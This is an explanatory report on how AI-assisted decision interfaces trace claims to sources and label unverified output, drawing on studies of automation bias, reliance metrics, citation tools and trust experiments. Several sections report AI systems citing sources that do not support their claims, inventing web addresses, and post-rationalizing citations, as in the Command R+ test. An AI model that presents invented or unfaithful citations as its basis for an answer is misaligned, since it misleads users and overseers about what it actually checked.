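# Evidence tracing and "to be verified" labels in AI-assisted decision interfaces

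## How AI output comes to be mistaken for checked information

An AI-assisted decision interface is the screen on which a person reads an AI system's output and decides whether to act on it. For example, a purchasing officer might read a recommendation about a supplier, or a doctor might read a summary of a patient's record. Many of these systems use large language models, which can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so designers have added features to help readers tell the two apart. Evidence tracing links each claim, meaning a statement that can be checked on its own, to the material behind it. A "to be verified" label marks a claim or a whole output that no person has verified yet. Other interfaces display the model's reasoning, run an automatic check, show a confidence score, or prevent users from accepting the output until they have looked at the evidence.

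All of these features address the same error, in which a user assumes that someone has checked a generated answer when nobody has. Users don't have to be gullible to make it. In most offices, a person has worked on any document with references, dates and a firm conclusion, so it is reasonable to treat such a document as checked. Generated text looks the same but hasn't been through that process. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about fifty papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu attribute the problem partly to the effort that checking takes. The systems produce a lot of new text quickly and evaluating it is hard work, so users often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead.

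A citation in a legal filing normally implies that a lawyer has read the judgment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle errors from chatbots that companies and institutions offer, lists rulings against lawyers who filed invented precedents. It also cites a public database that contained 1,434 cases of AI hallucination in legal proceedings by May 2026. The review describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as well, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. A customer who reads an answer on a company's own site has some reason to think that the company vouches for it.

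### An invented supplier

Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant recommends approving a supplier and offers three claims in support:

- The supplier's safety certificate is valid until 2027. The assistant links the certificate, which carries that date.
- The supplier passed an audit in 2025. The assistant links a notice in which the auditor postpones the audit.
- The supplier has no open recalls. The assistant gives no source.

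The three claims look much alike on the screen, so a buyer may count three reasons to approve the supplier when only one of them is good. The certificate claim is true and its source supports it, but the audit claim is false and its own source contradicts it. The recall claim could be true or false. An absence of recalls is also awkward to document, because the evidence would be a dated search of a recall register rather than a quotable passage.

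### Four kinds of assurance

The interface could show four kinds of information beside the audit claim. A link to the auditor's notice would show provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or programs have done to it since. "94% confident" would be a confidence indicator, which describes how sure the system is. A tick could show the result of an automatic check, in which software, often a second language model, compared the claim with the notice and classed it as supported. A note that a named colleague read the notice on a certain day and recorded a judgement would show human verification. This requires adequate evidence as well as a person, so a colleague who only glances at the notice's title has not verified the claim. Some systems store the outcome as the claim's verification status.

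Human verification is what a buyer ordinarily means by "checked". Provenance, confidence and automatic checks can each pass for it.

There is direct evidence that people treat cited AI output as checked. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched twenty university students use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. In most cases the students looked no further once they saw citations, especially if the answer seemed plausible. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, trusted a link because of its web suffix and because it appeared to come from the health service. The participant found out only when the interviewer asked about the page that it was training material on talking to people in distress, built around a mnemonic that shares the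 herb's name. The participant still thought the claims about thyme were correct because they sounded logical, but now had some doubt. Twenty students are too few to estimate a rate for the general public, and the sample may well exaggerate the effect because, as Seymour and colleagues point out, academic life teaches people to assume that a citation supports the sentence it follows. But that assumption is also fairly common outside universities, and the audit claim relies on it.

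People can also mistake a high confidence score for a sign that the output has been checked. A score of 94% is an estimate about the output, which can have that score even if nobody has opened the notice. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the checking.

Automatic checks cause confusion partly because the word "verified" on a screen doesn't identify who or what did the checking, so a reader can assume a person checked the output when only a program did. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation that markets its tool as reliable or already vetted invites users to treat each output as checked. They did not test this claim, and they say that whether an AI label raises or lowers scepticism is an empirical question.

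Several weaker assurances add up to the strong one only if they fail independently. Seymour and colleagues reviewed Copilot's answers and found spurious footnotes just as plausible as errors in the main text. They argue that a model that can make a mistake in its answer can make the same kind of mistake in the citation. The audit claim could have a genuine link, a high score and a tick that all depend on the same misreading of the notice. Users' own checks can have this weakness too. Many of the students said they would confirm important answers with a web search, but they also believed Copilot had found those answers by searching the web.

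### Automation bias

Even before language models, people relied on automated cues instead of looking and thinking for themselves. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied this habit in simulated flight tasks and called it automation bias. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the aid failed to flag, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it.

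Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a direct test in which 80 students steered a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directives on another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

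Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the contrary evidence was on the same screen. The aid still raised the average total score from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students 71.85. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 5.6 correct responses for the aided group and 11.8 for the unaided group on the other twelve events, where the aid was wrong or silent.

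Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This correlation among 39 people doesn't show which caused the other, but it fits the idea that users assume someone else has already done the checking.

Telling people to check did little. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every directive for half of them. This made no difference, and neither did the presence of a second crew member or an instruction that they must verify. Training that explained the two errors lowered commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the usual instructions, but did not reduce omission errors. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions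 cannot prevent it. "Prevent" is probably the right word, since Skitka's training removed only about a third of the commission errors.

The buyer can make the same two kinds of error as the students, but the students' error rates don't carry over because the tasks differ. Checking a gauge takes a glance, while the auditor's notice has to be opened and read. But the students also had to attend to a joystick throughout, and the buyer may have all afternoon. Accepting the audit claim when the contradicting notice is one click away is a commission error. Missing an expired insurance policy because the assistant never mentioned it would be an omission error. Links, scores and labels attached to claims can't do much to prevent omission errors, because there is no claim to attach them to.

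### Trust and reliance

Many studies of these features ask people how much they trust the system, which is different from what they do with its output. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust, roughly, as a person's expectation that an agent will help with a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Drawing on social psychology, they describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. Someone may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

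How much people trust an assistant can differ from how much they rely on it. A buyer who thinks poorly of the assistant may still approve the supplier because the shortlist is due, while one who thinks highly of it may still open every link because company rules require it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people relied on the right advice.

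Trust still matters because it guides reliance even where it does not determine it. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They add that trust can be more or less specific, applying to the whole system or to one of its functions. In the supplier case, the assistant might be very good at reading dates off certificates but very bad at finding recalls. A single rating of trust in "the assistant" would average the two and hide the difference the buyer most needs to know about.

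### Counting the errors

Researchers can count reliance if they know which outputs are right. Three definitions do most of the work:

Overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Underreliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

Appropriate reliance = (correct outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected) ÷ all outputs

When every decision is to accept or reject an output, appropriate reliance is the same as overall accuracy. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, appropriate reliance equals 1 − *w* × overreliance − (1 − *w*) × underreliance. Very different pairs of error rates can therefore produce the same total.

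Imagine two interfaces that each present the same 100 claims, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims accepted | 78 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong claims rejected | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Underreliance | 2.5% | 15% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong claims let through | 12 | 2 |

A and B both score 86%, but A accepts six times as many wrong claims. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong claim is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the total harm is 12*k* + 2 for A and 2*k* + 12 for B, so B is better whenever *k* is greater than 1. In a safety audit, *k* is presumably well above 1, though it may be below 1 for a restaurant recommendation.

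Overall accuracy becomes a worse guide as the model improves. If 95 of the 100 claims are correct and the two pairs of error rates stay the same, Interface A scores about 94.6% and B about 85.3%. A user who accepts everything unread scores 95%, higher than both, with an overreliance of 100%. With a good enough model, the interface that discourages checking altogether would rank highest in an evaluation that reports only accuracy.

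Studies report accuracy more often than any other measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, after excluding those with no objective measure of appropriate reliance, and found that 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and eight underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes other common measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Both measure the AI's influence but do not measure whether that influence was good.

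The plain rates can also count prior agreement as reliance. A buyer who already believed that the certificate ran until 2027 and then accepts the assistant's claim that it does may not have relied on the assistant at all. Raees and Papangelis describe two stricter measures that count only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. Both measures require participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies, but few people who use an assistant at work do that. Twenty of the studies also used novices, so there is little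 evidence on professionals.

All these measures work only if somebody knows the truth and the output is wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues note that generated text often meets neither condition. The supplier recommendation contains one right claim, one wrong claim and one undetermined claim, so it is unclear what "accepted a wrong output" would mean for the whole recommendation. Counting each claim separately helps with the mixture, but the recall claim can't be counted until somebody searches the register. Passi and colleagues also discuss a proposal to judge the user's policy of relying on the AI instead of the result. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it errs. That seems correct if the user knows how accurate the AI is on this kind of claim, but the buyer can't tell that from the screen.

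A good reliance score also doesn't show that anybody checked. A buyer who rejects the audit claim on a hunch counts as relying appropriately, while a buyer who opens the notice, skims the heading and accepts the claim has tried to verify it and failed. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate scepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their comparison examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism. The research gap is wider still for everyday use. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that researchers know very little about when or how ordinary users check an answer.

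## How a claim is traced to its source, and where the trace fails

To check the audit claim on the screen, the buyer has to find the passage in the auditor's notice that bears on it. Software can record this connection in advance as an evidence chain, which links a claim to its source passages through any intermediate steps. Building the chain takes five steps, and a mistake in any of them can leave the buyer with a link that opens and looks relevant but does not support the claim.

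### From a sentence to a stored link

Suppose the assistant had written its three reasons as one sentence: "It holds a valid certificate, passed last year's audit and has no open recalls." The software first splits this into separate claims, because a source may support one part and contradict another. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper, gives the example of a company that bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. A document could easily confirm the purchases without giving that reason for them.

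Next, the software rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it on its own. "Passed last year's audit" becomes a statement that names the supplier, the audit and the year. Source passages also need their context. In one error that Metropolitansky and Larson examined, their software picked the right line from a text about Nike, one reporting a decline in apparel units, but missed a header several lines higher that gave the region as North America, so it rejected a correct claim about that region.

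The third step searches the documents for candidate passages. Many systems convert the claim and every passage into vectors (long lists of numbers) and pick the passages whose vectors lie closest to the claim's. Closeness mostly reflects subject matter. The notice postponing the audit would rank high for the audit claim, because both mention the supplier, the audit and the year.

Only the fourth step tests whether a passage supports the claim. In VeriTrail, a claim is "fully supported" if a careful reader would naturally infer all of it from the source without outside knowledge. It is "inconclusive" if the source is ambiguous or conflicting, and otherwise "not fully supported". "Not fully supported" therefore covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it never mentions. A buyer checking a claim about an audit would want to know which applies, because contradicting evidence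 matters more than missing evidence.

Finally, the software stores the link. A useful record holds the claim, its place in the answer, the document, the exact supporting passage and the verdict. It should also hold a dated copy of the document, because web pages change and disappear, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cited but Not Verified*.

The certificate claim passes all five steps. The audit claim fails at the fourth, and the recall claim fails at the third, where the search finds no passage. A system that found the notice by subject but never ran the support test would produce the misleading link on the audit claim.

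### PaperTrail

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) is a well-documented system of this kind for researchers who ask a language model questions about a set of scientific papers. It works in three stages.

The first stage runs before anyone asks a question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paragraph of each paper, along with ten example claims. It is instructed to extract declarative claims that make one assertion each, stay faithful to the text, make sense alone and can be checked against evidence. SPECTER, a smaller model trained on scientific text, then turns each claim and each sentence of the paper into vectors. The system scores each sentence against the claim by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction. Sentences that score above 0.75 become candidate evidence, and the system adds the sentences just before and after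 them for context.

The second stage runs live. One model call answers the user's question with the papers in its context, and a separate call splits the answer into claims and evidence. A program then finds the exact characters of each claim in the answer so that the interface can highlight them.

In the third stage, the system matches the two sets. It narrows the stored paper claims to those closest to the user's question. Gemini then selects the relevant ones and pairs them with answer claims that mean the same thing. The system also compares the answer's evidence with the papers' evidence and flags the answer's evidence as potentially unsupported if the similarity is below 0.55. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose this permissive threshold after testing it on five examples. They wanted to catch answers that departed far from the papers without tiring users with warnings.

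The results appear beside the answer. Paper claims with a match are on teal cards under "Claims included in answer", and relevant paper claims without a match are on red cards under "Claims omitted from answer". A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

The red cards can reveal some omissions that links cannot. If the buyer's assistant had left out an expired insurance policy, a red card could show it, but only if the policy were among the documents and the filter treated it as relevant to the buyer's question.

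The 0.55 rule is weaker because it measures similarity, not support. "The supplier passed its 2025 audit" and "the supplier's 2025 audit is postponed" would probably score well above the threshold. Gemini might catch the difference when it matches claims, but it also wrote the answers in the study, so it could misread a source the same way in both steps.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail's claim extraction on two existing datasets. On the human-labelled dataset, the system recovered 88% of the reference claims, and 63% of the claims it extracted matched a reference claim. The second figure is probably too low, because the annotators labelled whole sentences and PaperTrail splits them further. On the other dataset, whose claims came from an older language model, the system recovered 62% of the reference claims, and 69% of its extracted claims matched one. This evaluation did not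 cover the matching or the 0.55 flag. The system took about 90 seconds per question on average. In the user experiment, it lowered trust but did not detectably change how much people edited the AI's text.

### Citations written with the answer and citations added afterwards

PaperTrail works out its links after the answer is written, while other systems ask the model to write citations as it answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) compares the main designs. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. In the simplest design, the model answers from memory and the system then looks for sources that agree. In another, the model reads retrieved documents and answers, and a second search supplies the citations. In a third, the model reads the documents and writes the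 answer and citations together.

Citations can be added to text from any model after it is written, but they can't then record how the model reached its answer. Citations written with the answer might record this, but they aren't guaranteed to. Neither design is clearly better in quality. According to Onweller and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared the two and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

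Wallat and colleagues distinguish two properties of citations that people often confuse, correctness and faithfulness. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the document was among those the model retrieved and causally influenced the statement. In their example, a model that can already name Germany's capital without a source could write "Berlin", then find a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. They call this post-rationalization, and readers cannot detect it from the citation, which looks the same as a faithful one.

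Researchers tested whether citations were faithful in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for cited answers. The model answered questions from a set of 1,444 real user queries, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each one into a different document and asked again. A faithful model should ignore a document that merely contains the phrase. When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). It did so in 57% of cases for relevant documents it had not cited before, and in 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

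The paper's abstract claims that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the test supports. The 57% is the share of doctored documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. A careful reader might also mistake a passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" for a real source. The experiment covered only one model, in a compressed version, but it does show that a model trained to cite can pick a source by matching words.

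This matters less if the buyer opens the linked certificate and reads the date, because the buyer then has good evidence whatever produced the claim. Otherwise, the buyer is trusting that the assistant used the certificate, and an assistant that got the date from somewhere else might repeat it after the certificate had changed. A search for documents that agree with an answer is also unlikely to turn up the one that contradicts it.

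### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually score correctness with two ratios:

Citation recall = claims that their cited sources support ÷ all claims that need a source

Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

The supplier recommendation has three claims and two citations, and only the certificate link supports its claim. Citation recall is therefore 1/3 (33%) and citation precision is 1/2 (50%). If the assistant dropped the link to the auditor's notice, precision would rise to 100%. If it kept that link and added two more sources that support the certificate claim, precision would rise to 3/4 (75%). Recall would stay at 33% in both cases, so precision can improve without any more of the claims being supported.

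Published measures vary, and readers can't always tell how from the names. In a worked example from *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit method for research agents, four of seven citations are accurate, so "citation accuracy" is 4/7. "Citation thoroughness" divides the same four by the number of source-statement pairs in which the source supports the statement. There are ten such pairs, so the score is 4/10. A low thoroughness score is less worrying than low recall, because a reader needs only one adequate source for a claim.

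Claims that rest on several sources together are harder to check. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim against each cited source separately, with 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If a report claims that a company bought two startups to expand into healthcare, it might cite one source for the first purchase, another for the second and a third for the strategy. None of these sources would score 1, even though together they fully support the claim.

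Neither ratio measures truth. If the auditor's notice itself contained a mistake, a claim that repeated it accurately would count as supported.

### Chains with several model steps

The calculation so far assumes one step between source and answer, but many systems have more. They summarise documents, merge the summaries and write the answer from the merged text. An error can enter at any step and be passed to the next as fact. Comparing the final claim with the original documents can reveal an error but not the step that introduced it.

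VeriTrail keeps the intermediate texts and represents the whole process as a graph. Each piece of text is a node, and an arrow runs from every text that served as input to the text that a step produced from it. Suppose that one model call turned the auditor's notice into a note reading "notice about the 2025 audit". A second call merged that note with others into a supplier profile, which reads "passed its 2025 audit", and a third wrote the recommendation from the profile. VeriTrail would work backwards from the claim:

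1. It compares the claim with the profile, which fully supports it.
2. It compares the claim with the note, which gives no result for the audit, so the verdict changes to "not fully supported".
3. It compares the claim with the notice, which contradicts it, and the verdict stays negative.

The profile is the last text that supported the claim, so VeriTrail identifies the merging step as the probable origin of the error. If a claim is still supported when the trace ends, the selected sentences form a trail from the answer back to the source. A program numbers every sentence and the model selects sentences by number, so the model cannot invent a sentence. The model also writes a summary of the sentences it selected, but the summary has no such safeguard.

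Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims. VeriTrail reached 84.6% on the books and 83.0% on the news, compared with 76.5% and 74.0% for the best alternative.

Those scores come from a strict setting in which VeriTrail stops at the first negative verdict. On the book data, this setting caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims, but more than half of its negative verdicts were wrong. When VeriTrail required three negative verdicts in a row, about three quarters of its negative verdicts were right, but it caught only 70.8% of the unsupported claims.

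Of the errors it caught, VeriTrail attributed only about a third in the book summaries and about a fifth in the news answers to the final step. The rest entered earlier, in texts that a user would not normally see. These shares are based on a few dozen claims per test run.

A common format for recording such chains has existed since well before language models. W3C's *PROV-DM*, from the World Wide Web Consortium, is the data model at the centre of a family of twelve documents published on 30 April 2013, according to Dublin Core. It records entities, activities and agents:

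- Entities are the things with a history, such as the notice, the note, the profile and the audit claim.
- Activities are what happened to them and when, such as summarising the notice or writing the recommendation.
- Agents bear responsibility, such as the auditor who issued the notice or the organisation that runs the assistant.

The model also records derivations, so the audit claim would derive from the profile, the profile from the note, and the note from the notice. These derivations could all be accurate and the claim still false, because they record where the claim came from, not whether the notice supports it. The record can also include a check, as an activity with its own agent, so an interface could show whether a colleague or a program marked the claim "verified".

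### Invented sources

A trace fails most completely when the source never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 web addresses, mostly from 2025-era systems that had answered 100 research questions. Eight of the systems were search assistants, which answer after a single query with search, and two were research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Software requested each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers counted an address as invented if it did not open and had no archived copy.

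Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open, depending on the system, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. Rao and colleagues call these lower bounds, but that seems too confident for the invented share, because it would also include real pages that the archive had never saved.

They also report that research agents invent a larger share of their web addresses than search assistants do, 10.7% against 4.8%. But the comparison included only two agents, and almost three quarters of their addresses came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which invented 13.3% of its addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for the search assistants, and about two thirds of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. The gap may therefore reflect Gemini more than research agents in general.

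In a second test, on expert questions from 32 fields, 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links were dead, compared with 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links are comparatively easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave these three models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their own answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each model. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. Rao and colleagues checked some of these in a real browser, and most were live.

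### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link is very weak evidence for the claim beside it. Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents on questions from a pool of 130. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. Another language model judged topic and factual support.

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. The share that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly every link from GPT-5.4 worked and 94% of the pages it cited were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim.

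Some of the failures may come from the method. The fact check failed a claim when the page contradicted it or left it out, but also when the judge was uncertain. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which it may not have been meant to support. The judge also compared each claim with one source at a time, so claims that needed two sources would fail. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, a fairly small sample for a benchmark of this size. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but these problems probably don't explain the whole gap between relevance and support.

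When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources, but the experiment covered only two models and did not test that explanation directly.

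More citations do not guarantee more accurate ones. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations per report, far more than the other systems, but its citation accuracy was notably lower than that of Perplexity's agent.

### Wrong synthesis

Sometimes every source is real and accurate, but the assistant combines them into a claim that none of them supports. For example, one document might report that a supplier's northern plant passed an audit, while another lists the southern plant as the origin of the goods. The claim "The goods come from an audited plant" would draw on both documents but be unsupported.

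Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, provide evidence that combining documents is where much of the damage occurs. They studied three open-source research systems in which several agents, each a model with its own task, pass text to one another. For sampled sentences, a language model compared what an agent wrote with what that agent had received, and classed any error as one of four types:

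- The sentence goes beyond the agent's inputs (a hallucination).
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The sentence has good cited input but carries no citation itself.
- The sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62%. The comparison isn't controlled, since the agents ran on different models and had different tasks.

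In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the main agent that writes it, and about 31% of those were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the agent had adequate support for a sentence but lost or omitted the link. In VeriTrail's results, by contrast, most errors came before the final step, so developers probably have to measure each system separately.

Hirsch and colleagues also told the main agent to avoid uncited information and gave it original source snippets instead of another agent's notes. Together, these two fixes raised citation recall by 5% without lowering the quality of the reports. To check the method, graduate students classified 50 sentences by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 76% of the time.

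| Study | Systems | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, April 2026 | Eight search assistants and two research agents | Software requested each address and searched an archive for the dead ones | 3–13% of addresses probably invented, 5–18% dead |
| Rao and colleagues, April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | Software requested each address | 4.2%, 8.5% and 9.4% dead |
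| Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | Eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models as research agents | A language model compared each claim with the cited page | 23–61% of citations failed the fact check |
| Hirsch and colleagues, August 2026 | Main agents of MS-Agent, AI-Q and TrajectoryKit | A language model compared each sentence with the agent's own inputs | Errors in 17%, 31% and 93% of sentences |

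These rates have different denominators, so they shouldn't be averaged. The last row counts only the errors that the main agent added, not those it inherited. MS-Agent's 17% looks good partly because it excludes errors inherited from the separate agent that drafts its chapters, which made mistakes in 62% of sentences. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model than the other two. Newer models have replaced most of the commercial ones in the table and may have different rates.

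### Links too coarse to check, and evidence the system never found

A correct link can still be of little use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that most systems attach sources to whole documents, paragraphs or sentences. If the certificate claim linked to a 60-page quality manual with the certificate somewhere in the appendix, the citation would count as correct, but a busy buyer might not find the page. Similarly, a single citation after a sentence with three claims doesn't show which of them it covers.

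Failures are hardest to notice when the system never looked for the right evidence. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies a chatbot that answers questions about food from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs, such as a food and a chemical it contains. It divides the chatbot's possible errors into three layers: the answer may misstate the retrieved facts, the system may have retrieved the wrong facts, or the database may misrepresent its source papers.

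*VArify* keeps its intermediate results, including the sub-questions, name matches, retrieved facts and excerpts from papers, so that a user can find where the search went wrong. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the system matched "gout" to an entry but did not recognise "spinach" as something to look up, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table beside the answer. The system also sends some sub-questions to a language model that answers from memory, and those answers have no source to trace.

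Lee and colleagues conclude that users cannot verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. This applies to the recall claim. If the assistant never searched the recall register and the buyer has not heard of a recall, the linked documents would not reveal one. A stored record of the assistant's searches would at least show the buyer whether it had checked the register.

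## What listing sources does to trust, checking and accuracy

The buyer usually sees an evidence chain as a few links beside or below the answer. The links make the answer easier to check, but they also make it look well supported to a buyer who never clicks them. Both effects lead the buyer to accept a correct answer. When the answer is wrong, easier checking helps the buyer catch the error while the appearance of support encourages them to accept it, and it takes an experiment to find out which effect is stronger.

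Experiments published in 2025 seem to give conflicting results on the effects of listing sources. In two, citations raised people's trust, apparently even when the citations were worthless. In a third, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

### Citations and stated trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered each question in up to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it. For about half of the people who saw citations, the addresses came from a Google search on the answer. For the rest, the software picked them at random from the results for other people's questions, so they could be unrelated to the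 answer.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was already high without citations, and the gain from adding them was small, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. There was no detectable difference in trust between one citation and five.

According to the paper's abstract, trust also rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thinner. In a regression that controlled for demographics, citations added 0.39 points to trust and their being random subtracted 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. Applying the same penalty to the raw averages gives a gain of about 0.25. Ding and colleagues don't report a direct test comparing all answers that had random citations with answers that had none. They compared uncited answers with answers whose random citations people had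 checked, and found no significant difference (7.73 against 7.55). Their main tests also treat 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so the results look more certain than they are.

A larger experiment gives better evidence on invalid citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine search queries on public affairs, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. Some participants saw the text with references and clickable links, and others without. Li and Aral also randomised whether the references were valid or invalid, and the invalid ones included invented and broken links.

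References raised both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid references. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. When Li and Aral analyzed the nine topics separately, they found a significant increase for only three: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of police and policies against inflation.

Neither experiment shows that people came to trust something false. Ding and colleagues did not mark the answers right or wrong, and Li and Aral kept the text the same with and without references. But invalid references still raised trust, even though they gave readers no better reason to believe the text. The recall claim in the supplier case has no source, and a link to almost any page about the supplier would probably make it look more credible.

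### An experiment with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people used the answers. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. The response was correct or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

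"Explanation" here means supporting details, such as the population figures for Brazil and the continent, not an account of how the model reached its answer. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves. They got no feedback on whether Theta was right.

| Response | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with correct answers | Accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
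| Answer alone | 78.2% | 67.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 52.6% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy on correct and wrong answers, since Theta was wrong half the time. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with correct ones by about six. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

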